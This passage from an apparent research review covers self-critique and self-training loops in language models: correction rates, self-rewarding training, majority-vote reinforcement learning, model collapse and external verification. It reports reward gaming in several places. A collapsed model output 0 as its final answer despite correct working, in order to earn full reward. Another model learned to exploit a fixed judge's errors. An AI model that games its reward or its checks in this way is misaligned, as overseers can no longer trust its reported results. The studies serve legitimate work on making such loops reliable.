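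After this training, repeated self-assessment and revision helped. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the average proof score rose as the limit on attempts increased from one to eight, and the proofs the model rated best scored above average. But Shao and colleagues' own verifier gave those scores, so a flaw that both the verifier and the writer missed wouldn't lower them.

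Better evidence comes from a larger search in which human experts graded the results. A single model wrote 64 proofs per problem, assessed each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For each fully solved problem, at least one proof passed all 64 checks. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof.

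These results show that a trained critic can guide a long closed loop on problems that take people hours. The critic's reliability still came from the mathematicians' grades, at least at first. In the last two rounds of training, labels from the models replaced the human ones, which raises a separate question about what happens when a model's judgements change its own weights.

### Correction within a single response

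Models also check their work before they finish an answer, which leaves no separate critique to inspect. Tsui counted words and phrases that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". On school mathematics, models without a reasoning stage produced almost three times as many of these signals when the error came from someone else as when it was in their own reply. By contrast, when several reasoning models continued from an error of their own, they most often began with such a word.

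When a model corrects a long solution, it has to restart no later than the first faulty step. If the first error is in step 4 of 10 and the model resumes from step 6, the new steps build on that error. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had models write one complete reasoning step at a time. When a check rejected the answer, the model named the first faulty step, a program deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from what remained.

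Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models on six sets of questions. Models found the first error more reliably in these separate steps than in ordinary running text, and the advantage grew with model size. When the researchers used an answer key to select which solutions to repair, accuracy was 20–40% higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, although part of that gain came from writing in separate steps before any correction. Using the key also ensured that no correct answer was made wrong. When the models had to select the solutions themselves, the method still helped on balance. The researchers identify the model's initial judgement of whether a solution is right or wrong as the main weakness.

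Stav and colleagues suggest that this kind of checking is one reason for the small gains they saw from a separate loop in Google's Gemini Pro models.

### Where a second look helps

Stav and colleagues tested the same models on tasks that differ in how much the prompt reveals about a mistake. In their logic puzzles, the prompt contains the formula needed to check an answer. BBEH contains difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE contains expert-level questions, many of which require specialist knowledge. The table gives the EIR and then the ECR, calculated from their counts of changed answers. The last two columns cover multiple-choice questions.

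| Model | Logic puzzles | BBEH | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% / 50% | 35% / 12% | 63% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% / 74% | 38% / 20% | 77% / 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% / 68% | 8% / 11% | 63% / 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% / 58% | 23% / 27% | 52% / 19% |
| Gemini Pro | 0% / 100% | 3% / 25% | 27% / 16% |

On the logic puzzles, the critics repaired at least half of the wrong answers and damaged few correct ones. (Gemini Pro's 100% is based on only seven wrong answers.) On HLE, accuracy rose for every model, but the rise alone doesn't show that self-correction worked. Claude Haiku 4.5 started with 22 correct answers out of 200, lost 17 of them and gained 22 others. This is closer to answering the questions again from scratch than to finding mistakes, and it raised accuracy because the model had so few correct answers to lose.

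The tasks within BBEH show a similar pattern. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 23 kinds of task for how easy an answer is to check and how much reasoning it needs. Average gains from self-correction tended to be larger on tasks rated easier to check and on those rated as needing more reasoning, with rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.54 (1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly). Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, which use clues to determine who lives in which house, and by 12.7 on arithmetic with times and dates. It fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations and by 3.4 on recognising sarcasm.

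The pattern has exceptions. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points on geometric shapes, which the judges rated as needing a lot of reasoning, and it rose most on zebra puzzles, which they rated as only moderately easy to check. The judges were two language models, though they largely agreed with each other.

### Which errors the critic could detect

Control engineers ask whether two different states would ever produce different readings. For a critic, the corresponding question is whether a correct draft and a faulty one would lead to different verdicts, given the prompt, the model's knowledge and the computation it can afford. Usable information makes this more exact. Let E be 1 if the draft contains a certain error and 0 if it doesn't. The error is observable to the critic if

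I_V(prompt and draft → E) > 0

where V now stands for the judgements that the model can actually make.

Unlike the matrix C of a physical sensor, V can grow. The remainder test rejected 3,942 as the product of 47 and 86, but it would pass 4,402, which is too large by 360, a multiple of 9. All such errors lie in an unobservable direction for that test. Using only arithmetic, the critic can add a second test, equivalent to another row in C, that checks remainders on division by 11. It rejects 4,402, which leaves a remainder of 2, because the correct product leaves 5. Together, the tests miss only errors that are multiples of 99.

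| Error in the draft | What could reveal it | Can the critic detect it unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| An unsatisfied clause in a logic puzzle | The formula in the prompt | Usually, by careful checking |
| A wrong product | A second method of calculation | Usually |
| Two dates that contradict each other | The draft itself | Yes, but not which date is wrong |
| A wrong score for a half-remembered game | Recognition of the right score | Often |
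| A misreading of the question | The question | Only if the critic doesn't misread it too |
| A fact that has since changed | Knowledge that the old answer has expired | Unreliably |
| A date the model never learned | Nothing in the prompt or the weights | No |

The row on changed facts comes from another experiment by Davidson and colleagues. They taught models an invented fact and then trained them on a new answer to the same question. The models gave the new answer when asked the question, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to verify them. A model in that state, used as a critic, would pass a draft containing the old answer even though it would give the new one if asked directly.

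Even when a critic can detect an error, the base-rate effect still applies. Take a critic that accepts 80% of correct drafts and rejects 88% of wrong ones, as GPT 5.4 did with basketball scores. If a tenth of the drafts are wrong, the critic is right 81% of the time, while accepting every draft would be right 90% of the time. Out of 100 drafts, it would reject 18 correct ones and about 9 wrong ones, so a reviser that acted on every rejection would rewrite about two correct drafts for each wrong one.

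## Loops in which the model is trained on its own judgements

Training a model on its own judgements is like recalibrating a sensor with the sensor's own readings. It has produced large early gains, but some longer runs have ended in collapse.

### Training on the model's own scores

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, began with Llama 2 70B, an open model of the time, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote the examples of judging, but the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers as people had. Human rankings had therefore calibrated the critic before the loop started. One cycle then had five steps:

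1. A separate, fixed chat model wrote new requests in the style of the human examples.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each request.
3. The same model scored each answer out of 5, three times over, and the researchers took the average.
4. The best- and worst-scoring answers to a request formed a pair, unless their scores were equal.
5. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method for such pairs, made the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

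The retrained model then wrote and scored the answers for the next cycle.

| | Before the loop | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Critic's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Average answer length (before = 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The critic improved along with the answers, even though the new training data contained almost nothing that resembled judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following the instruction to judge. But most of the critic's skill came from people. Training on the 1,630 examples had raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two cycles of the loop added only three percentage points.

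The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgements, which the growing length of the answers may have influenced. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and they also preferred the later versions. The training did not improve performance in mathematics, which fits their view that it mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

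Two cycles are too few to show whether the gains last. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran a similar loop for three cycles on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 20.3% after the first cycle, 21.8% after the second and 16.9% after the third. The experiment used the same requests in every cycle, and the paper suggests that new ones might have prevented the drop.

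### Training on the majority answer

When questions have short answers, a majority vote among the model's own answers can replace a written critique. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* At each training step, they sampled 32 of the model's solutions to each of 16 mathematics problems and treated the most common final answer to each problem as correct. Solutions with that answer received a reward of 1 and the others received 0, and reinforcement learning made the rewarded solutions more probable. The updated model's answers then decided the vote on the next 16 problems.

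Training a model towards its own most common answers can raise its accuracy without an answer key. Suppose the model's most common answer is right on 70 of 100 problems, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer more often. Its accuracy starts at 51%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each problem, accuracy rises to 70% but no further.

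*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 whether or not that answer is right. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a related loop, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Both loops are forms of sharpening, so they should plateau.

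The early results were consistent with this. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on competition problems from outside the training sets. Its accuracy peaked at about double the original model's. With two of the three training sets, the loop did as well as training with an answer key.

The third set, DAPO, contained 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward that the model gave itself suddenly increased. The collapsed model produced almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Identical answers always agree, so these outputs received the highest possible reward.

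*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a small Qwen model after 846 training steps. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model reached the correct 68.4 grams in its working. Asked for the top speed of a wheel, it wrote the correct formula in its working. It gave 0 as the final answer to both questions and received full reward. The model could still solve the problems, but it had learned not to report the solutions.

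Sharpening each problem separately can't explain this, because 0 was presumably not the most likely answer to either question at the start. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to the weights that all problems share, through which training on one problem changes the answers to the others. In its experiments, removing a direction of change common to all problems prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Larger training sets made the collapse worse. But correcting only the imbalance among final answers did not preserve accuracy in a full network, because another shared pattern then became unstable.

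Shafayat and colleagues also ran the loop on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on its answers and accuracy stayed high, which fits the effect of set size. Once all 32 solutions to a problem agree, none earns more than the average reward, so that problem no longer changes the weights. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the solutions still disagree.

Adjusting the training settings does not seem to prevent failure. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared several methods that reward a model for its own confidence or consistency (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). All of them eventually failed, whatever the settings, though they helped when the model's initial confidence matched its correctness. This is strong evidence against very long runs with such rewards, but it doesn't directly cover rewards based on written critiques.

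Keeping the labels fixed made training much more stable. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem, stored the results and trained on those. Performance was similar to that with changing votes. The stored labels contained errors, but these no longer changed with the model. Training on the easiest third of DAPO also delayed the collapse, and the researchers could select those problems by the strength of the original vote, without an answer key. They could also stop training before the collapse by tracking accuracy on 1% of DAPO, for which they used the key.

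Training against a fixed judge can fail even where training against fixed labels works. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) describes a system that writes its own search tasks, attempts them and judges the results. When the judge stayed fixed, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Continuing to train the judge on the system's own data greatly reduced the problem, and some real data improved accuracy further. The model probably can't exploit fixed labels in this way because they stay the same whatever it writes. A fixed judge scores each new answer, so training can find the kinds of answer that it overrates.

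### Refitting a model to its own samples

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also reduce the variety of what it produces, even if nobody scores the output. Researchers call this decline model collapse, though they don't agree on a formal definition.

The simplest example is a "model" that consists only of a bell curve with a mean and a variance. A researcher fits the curve to n real numbers, draws n new numbers from it, fits a new curve to those, and so on. If the true variance is σ², then after t fits

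expected variance of the model = σ²·(1 − 1/n)^t

expected squared error of its mean = σ²·(1 − (1 − 1/n)^t)

The model's expected variance and the expected squared error of its mean always add up to σ², the original variance. A sample's variance around its own mean is on average slightly smaller than the variance of the curve it came from, and the expected squared error of the mean grows by the same amount. Eventually the model produces the same number every time, typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean. The error does not grow forever, because the mean moves in smaller and smaller steps as the variance shrinks.

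Keeping the old data changes the result. Suppose the researcher adds each new batch to a pool that still contains the real numbers and all earlier batches, and fits the curve to the whole pool. The batch added before fit t makes up only 1/t of the pool, so its random error moves the mean by only 1/t as much. The expected squared error of the mean is then at most

(σ²/n)·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.64·σ²/n

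The table shows the results for n = 100 and σ = 1.

| Number of fits | Variance, new data replace old | Typical error of the mean, new data replace old | Variance, data accumulate | Typical error of the mean, data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

After 100 fits, only 1% of the accumulated pool is real data. The error stops growing because each new batch has so little weight, but nothing corrects the error already there.

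Training on a fixed proportion of real data pulls the model back towards that data. If the real data have weight 1 and the model's latest output has weight λ, the new mean is (real mean + λ·old mean)/(1 + λ). Each round therefore multiplies the existing error by a = λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 when the weights are equal and 0.9 when the model's output has nine times the weight of the real data.

*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to many models that train on one another's output. It uses a matrix that measures how strongly an error in one model's output can pass into another model's next round of training. If all the matrix's eigenvalues have absolute value below 1, small errors near a fixed point die out. The matrix has much the same role as A in the estimator's error equation. For a single bell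 curve of known variance, the matrix reduces to λ/(1 + λ), which is always below 1, but for more complicated models a large λ can remove the guarantee that errors die out.

In the bell curve example, sampling noise alone causes collapse more slowly as the sample grows. With n = 100, the variance halves after 69 rounds, but with a million samples it would take about 690,000. Any rapid collapse in a large model must therefore have other causes. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) suggest errors from the limits of the model and its training, and low-temperature sampling, which removes rare outputs from the next training set.

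When a model selects its own training samples, its output can narrow much faster. If the bell-curve model keeps only the half of its samples closest to its own mean before each new fit, the variance falls to about 14% of its previous value each round, and to 0.3% of its original value after three rounds. The mean hardly moves, so any initial error in it remains.

### Filtering with someone else's judgement

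A filter can improve the model if it contains information that the model lacks. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this for linear regression, where y = x·θ + noise and the model has to estimate θ. In each round, the model generates pairs of x and y, a verifier accepts or rejects each pair, and the next model trains on the accepted ones. The verifier has its own estimate θ_c and accepts a pair if

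|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r·|x| + σ_c

where r sets how much disagreement it allows and σ_c allows for noise. The model learns only which pairs passed. Even so, accepted pairs tend to lie closer to the verifier's estimate than rejected ones do, so each round of training moves the model towards θ_c.

Suppose the true value of a number is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model starts at 7. If each round halves the model's distance from the verifier's estimate, the model moves to 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75, and approaches 11. Its error falls from 3 to 1 to 0, then rises towards 1, so a developer who continued past the second round would lose part of the gain. A model that started at 13 would improve in every round, but its error would never fall below 1.

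The controller with the biased thermometer settled away from its target in the same way. A stricter verifier (a smaller r) speeds up convergence without changing the end point. Yi and colleagues prove that the model converges to θ_c if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. They note that without a verifier, the update only copies the old estimate, plus some noise. In the error recursion, filtering lowers *a* from 1 to less than 1.

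They also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, starting the image generator with only 500 real images. In each round, a separate network picked the most realistic tenth of the generated images for training. On a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), the best generator reached 21.2 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.6 for one trained directly on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images degraded badly. However, the best filter had learned from all 60,000 real images, so the loop transferred knowledge that people had already collected. With weaker filters, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

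Even a perfect verifier helps little if the model's answers vary too little. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that has access to the true answer and accepts any answer within a distance δ of it. If δ is well below σ̃, the amount of randomness in the model's answers, and enough answers pass, then each round multiplies the squared error from the original model by a factor roughly proportional to (δ/σ̃)⁴. With too little randomness, the model already fits most of the accepted answers well, so it learns little from them. An intermediate amount worked best in the simulations, for much the same reason that engineers add a test signal to a control loop.

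A stricter check also leaves fewer examples. When training updated only some of the model's parameters, tightening the threshold first reduced the error and then increased it.

### When repeated training changes little

Collapse is far from universal. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's tendencies grow stronger when each new model is trained on the previous one's output. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave each model one of seven traits: "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone), superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, general misalignment, or pessimism about NVIDIA shares.

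Roe and colleagues started each chain by training a model on a small set of examples that expressed the trait. That model then answered open-ended questions, and its answers became the training data for the next model. In the main experiments, each cycle started from the original model, so the trait could pass from one cycle to the next only through the training data. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait out of 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

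Most traits stayed about the same or faded. With enough data, "bliss" persisted for 20 cycles without getting stronger. Superstitious optimism grew in a chain that began with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 new ones per cycle, but with 26 initial examples it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. When the researchers repeated the 24-example chain ten times from the same first model, changing only the random choices, the growth never recurred. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repetitions, but in none when they also retrained the first model.

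In another setting, models wrote free-form documents instead of answers. Only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification, though some of those cases were easier to reproduce. The clearest examples used small amounts of data, where random errors should matter most. Amplification also tended to damage the text. In one chain, the model scored near the maximum for superstitious optimism while producing little except lucky emojis.

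The main exception was preference training with DPO, which used the newest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. When each cycle continued from the latest weights, the traits studied reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme level. The answers stayed fairly coherent according to the judge, although their sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits grew in only one configuration, and that growth ended after the second cycle.

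One interpretation, using the error recursion, is that copying a trait from text tends to lose some of it, which corresponds to *a* at or below 1 with no steady push. The preference pairs add a push *b* in the same direction every time. Continuing from the latest weights keeps all the earlier pushes, while restarting discards most of them.

These experiments are weaker evidence about self-critique, because no model judged the outputs inside the loop. Roe and colleagues set up DPO to favor the newest answers, to represent users whose tastes follow the latest model. A critic with a consistent preference, such as for long or agreeable answers, could push the model in a similar way. Roe and colleagues also used fairly small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, and they caution that the results may not hold for training at the scale of leading developers.

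### What the reviews conclude

Reviews of the field are often more pessimistic. Xie and Hu write that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, that it can appear within a few generations, and that recovery is nearly impossible. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, argue that a learning loop is reliable only if at least one stage has an anchor outside the model. They contrast the mixed record of self-correction with the success of methods that check final answers or run programs. Their paper is theoretical, with no experiments of its own, and they present the claim as something to test.

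Wu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a more moderate position in their survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that nobody has shown unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. They name the quality of feedback and independent validation among the main constraints.

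The disagreement with Roe and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because a loop can lose variety without a trait growing. The restarted chains were also not fully closed. Every cycle went back to a model that had learned from human text, which kept an outside influence in the loop even though no new human data entered it.

Still, "inevitable" is too strong as a practical forecast. The bell curve does collapse in the long run, but developers don't retrain a model hundreds of thousands of times. Yi and colleagues also trained a small model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds without a filter, and its score only fluctuated around the starting value. The majority-vote results are a reason for concern, because the collapse came within a single training run. The loops that fail quickly seem to be those that reward the model in a consistent direction and keep building on the latest weights.

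### Drift despite unit tests

An outside measurement prevents only the errors it can detect. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, both to put bugs into working programs and to repair them. They used unit tests, which run a program and compare its results with the expected ones, to check whether a bug was real and whether a repair worked. The model received the highest reward for writing bugs that it could repair in some, but not all, of four attempts, so the bugs should get harder as its repairs improve.

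Unit tests can't show whether a bug resembles the mistakes that people or models make in practice. In control terms, realism was an unobservable direction, and the bugs drifted along it. The model kept improving at repairing its own strange bugs, but its success on realistic bugs rose and then fell, with the largest drop on bugs that people had written or edited.

To address this, the researchers used a reference set of 900 bugs from four sources. They sometimes gave the model a reference bug to repair instead of one of its own, and added a reward for writing bugs similar to those in the set. The table shows the share of bugs repaired on 127 new programming tasks.

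| Source of the bug | Ordinary self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|
| People | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| People editing a model's faulty code | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The original model averaged 25.8%, and ordinary self-play raised this to 29.1%. Adding only the reference bugs to self-play raised the average to 29.5%, while adding only the similarity reward raised it to 30.9%. Adding both worked much better than adding either alone. As few as 50 reference bugs helped.

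Most of the gain was on bugs written by models. On purely human bugs the difference was 1.3 points, or fewer than two of the 127 tasks, although these were among the bugs where drift had hurt performance most. Choi and colleagues chose which version of each model to test by its results on separate realistic bugs, so they may have tested the ordinary self-play model from before the worst of its decline.

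The contents of the reference set also determined what the model learned. When the set contained only human-written bugs, the model repaired 67.5% of the human-written bugs in the test but only about 11% of the bugs from the two language models.

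## How much outside checking is enough

Many loops get outside checks only some of the time. Tests may cover part of a program, and a person may read only every tenth draft. Control engineers have studied the same situation in systems whose sensor readings sometimes fail to arrive.

### Measurements that arrive only sometimes

In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004), Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues asked how many readings a Kalman filter can lose. They were considering wireless sensor networks, where each reading reaches the estimator with probability p and is otherwise lost. When a reading is missing, the filter predicts as usual and skips the correction.

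Suppose the state is a single number that the sensor measures directly, and each step multiplies an existing error by g, the *a* of the earlier error recursion. If g is above 1, the mean squared error stays bounded only if

p > 1 − 1/g²

*Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (Censi, 2009) gives a short proof that the average variance is finite only if (1 − p)·g² is below 1. The chance of k missing readings in a row is (1 − p)^k, and such a gap multiplies the variance by g^(2k). The average therefore contains the terms ((1 − p)·g²)^k, whose sum is finite only under that condition.

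If the readings that arrive are exact and each step adds fresh noise of variance q, the mean variance just before a fix is

q / (1 − (1 − p)·g²)

When g = 1, this equals q/p, because fixes are 1/p steps apart on average and each step adds q. Any positive rate of fixes then stops the drift. For the boat, where q is 1 square metre, an exact fix at one step in ten leaves a mean variance of 10 square metres, or a typical error of about 3 m.

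| g | Lowest p that bounds the mean squared error | Lowest p that bounds the mean absolute error | Mean variance before a fix, p = 20% | Mean variance before a fix, p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None needed | None needed | 2.8q | 1.7q |
| 1 | Any above 0 | Any above 0 | 5q | 2q |
| 1.1 | 17% | 9% | 31q | 2.5q |
| 1.25 | 36% | 20% | No limit | 4.6q |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | No limit | No limit |

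*Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) proves that the threshold does not depend on the size of the noise, as long as there is some, so a better sensor does not lower it. The paper also shows that the threshold can be higher when a single reading leaves some growing errors mixed together. Suppose two quantities both double at every step, one of them also changes sign each time, and the sensor measures only their sum. Even-step readings give the sum of the two starting values, and odd-step readings give the difference. The filter needs both kinds of reading, which raises the threshold from 75% to about 94%.

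The change at the threshold is less abrupt than it seems. Censi found a lower threshold for the mean absolute error (see the table). Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, proved that the filter's variance settles into a stable pattern of ups and downs at any positive arrival rate. Below the threshold, rare long gaps between measurements make the average variance infinite. With g = 1.1 and p = 10%, half of all gaps end within seven steps, when the variance is about 13q. But one gap in 200 lasts more than 50 steps, and by then the variance has passed 65,000q.

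Regular checks avoid these gaps. If errors double at every step and an exact fix comes every fourth step, the variance never exceeds 85q. If each step instead has a one-in-four chance of an exact fix, the average variance grows without limit. A developer with a fixed number of checks should space them evenly.

### What the formula would need from a language model

To apply the threshold to a self-critique loop, a developer would need a measure of error that can keep growing, such as the number of false statements in a long report. The developer could plant a few false statements, run the loop without checks, and count how many more each one leads to per round, which gives g. The lower threshold, 1 − 1/g, would apply to the average number of errors.

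The developer would also have to find out whether checks go missing at random. Tests are often absent for unusual inputs, where mistakes are also more likely, and in that case the formula underestimates how much checking is needed. Finally, the filter removes an error by arithmetic once a reading reveals it, but a language model has to make the correction itself and may fail.

For questions with short answers, the two-state model of accuracy is more useful. In that model, the share of wrong answers is bounded even without outside checks, so the checks change where accuracy settles. The loop with an EIR of 2% and an ECR of 10% settles at 83.3% without them. If an outside test runs in a random share p of the rounds, and in those rounds the model damages no correct answers and repairs 40% of the wrong ones, accuracy settles at 90.9% when p is 20% and at 96.2% when p is 50%. Settling at 95% requires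 the test in about 41% of rounds.

### What each kind of check can miss

A check can be only partly outside the model. When a computer runs a test, the result does not depend on the model's assessment of its work, but the model may have written the test and chosen the expected result.

| Check | Errors it may share with the model | Errors it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Run of tests that people wrote | A misreading of an ambiguous request | Faults in cases that no test covers |
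| Run of tests that the model wrote | Any misreading of the request | Faults in cases that the model overlooked |
| Proof checker | None in the steps of the proof | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Retrieved documents | Falsehoods that also appear in the training text | Errors on points the documents do not mention |
| A person | Common misconceptions | Errors beyond the person's knowledge or attention |
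| Another model | Errors learned from similar text | Errors that both models make |

Retrieved documents are less independent than they look, because the model usually chooses the search terms and interprets what it finds. A document can also be out of date, or another language model may have written it.

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the source of a test matters, using SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. One agent wrote a test from each report, and a program confirmed that the test failed on the faulty code. A second agent, which could not change the test, then repaired the code, with up to five revisions if the test still failed. All results in the table use the same repair agent, an untrained Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. A test counts as valid if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the official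 repair.

| Source of the test | Valid tests | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| The Qwen model after training to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| Official tests | – | 69.4% |

The loop did worse with the model's own tests than with no test, although it had more chances to revise. Tao and colleagues give the example of a bug that occurs only when a list is empty. An agent that overlooks this case will repair the code for other lists, test it only on those and conclude that it works. Writing the test in a separate conversation keeps the repair agent from adjusting it to fit the patch, but both agents may still misread the bug report in the same way.

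A stronger model can benefit from its own tests. GPT-5.6 repaired 81.5% of the bugs without tests and 85.7% with tests it wrote. On SWE-bench Pro, where a correct repair usually has to pass more tests, its own tests raised the rate only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while official tests raised it to 73.4%. One generated test probably covered too little of the required behaviour.

People can notice that an answer does not meet their needs, which the model may have no way of knowing. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model asked to improve flawed answers resolved 70% of the issues in naturally occurring examples without the user's comment and 89% with it. A small model resolved 26% without the comment and 53% with it. The evaluation measured whether the new answer dealt with the user's complaint, so it would not show when the user was mistaken.

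With another model as the check, both its error rate and its overlap with the first critic matter. If two critics accept shares f₁ and f₂ of wrong drafts, the share that both accept is

f₁·f₂ + D

where D is zero if their errors are independent. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, estimated D at 0.06 for two Qwen models that judged repaired programs. If each critic accepted 10% of wrong programs, both would then accept 7% of them instead of 1%. A DeepSeek model's errors had almost no correlation with those of the larger Qwen model, but it was a much worse judge. When the researchers set each critic to accept 70% of all programs, 24% of those DeepSeek accepted were wrong, compared with 4% for the larger Qwen model.

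### Does a failed test help the model repair the program?

When a program fails a test, the model gets both information and another attempt. To separate the two effects, researchers have compared test-guided repair with having the model write a new solution without seeing the failed program.

*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) collected 488 faulty programs from three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters. Of these, 212 passed every test a user would have had and failed only hidden ones. The visible tests narrowed the fault down to a small enough part of the program in only 44 cases (9%). Jha therefore also used hidden tests to locate faults, which increased the number of usable programs to 177.

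For each of these programs, the model made 16 attempts of each of three kinds. It rewrote the passage that the failing tests pointed to, rewrote a passage of the same length elsewhere as a placebo, or wrote a complete new solution from the original problem. The new solutions passed all the tests in 10.1% of attempts, the targeted edits in about 4.4% and the placebo edits in 1.1%. New solutions solved 40 problems that targeted edits did not, compared with only 3 solved by targeted edits alone. Targeted edits did better than placebo edits, which suggests that knowing where to edit helped, but the difference was not statistically significant for any single model.

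Targeted edits often failed because the model wrote the same passage again, leaving the program unchanged in 49% of attempts. The code on either side of the gap presumably led the model to reproduce the original passage, including the fault. When Jha widened the gap from one line to five, exact repetition almost disappeared, but fresh attempts still did better overall. Fresh attempts had an even larger advantage with a fourth model, from a different company, but no advantage with Gemma 4, one of the original three.

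A targeted edit takes about 22 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 371 for a full solution. But 16 targeted edits solved only 6.8% of the problems, fewer than a single fresh attempt did.

In Jha's experiment, the tests only determined where to edit, and the model did not see the failure message. Two studies of small code models did give the model information about the failure. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), test results improved the pass rate by at most 2.6 points over a placebo message, and none of the differences was significant. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, showing the model its own failed program lowered the pass rate by 6 to 7 points compared with a fresh attempt. At 7 billion, fresh attempts and the best form of feedback did about equally well. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found that facts from running the program offset the harm of showing the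 failed code, but the model then did only as well as it did with a fresh attempt.

Outside tests are still needed to identify a correct solution among 16 new ones. For these models, the tests were more useful for deciding which program to accept than for guiding the next edit.

The results may not carry over to larger systems, where starting again means redoing hours of work. Jha cites an experiment on teams of AI agents in which targeted intervention repaired 20% of 536 failures, while an unguided rerun repaired only 7%. Tao and colleagues found that good tests clearly improved results on real software, but they did not compare those results with fresh attempts given the same resources.

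### Evidence about an earlier version

A true test result can mislead the model if the program has changed since the test. Gao and colleagues took 27 short programming tasks and saved one wrong and one correct program for each. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters then revised each program once, in five runs per task. The prompt allowed them to leave the program unchanged. Every count in the table is out of 135.

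| Information given | 7B: wrong programs repaired | 7B: correct programs broken | 14B: wrong programs repaired | 14B: correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current detailed test results | 113 | 5 | 120 | 4 |
| Current pass or fail only | 105 | 0 | 115 | 4 |
| No test result | 97 | 0 | 126 | 10 |
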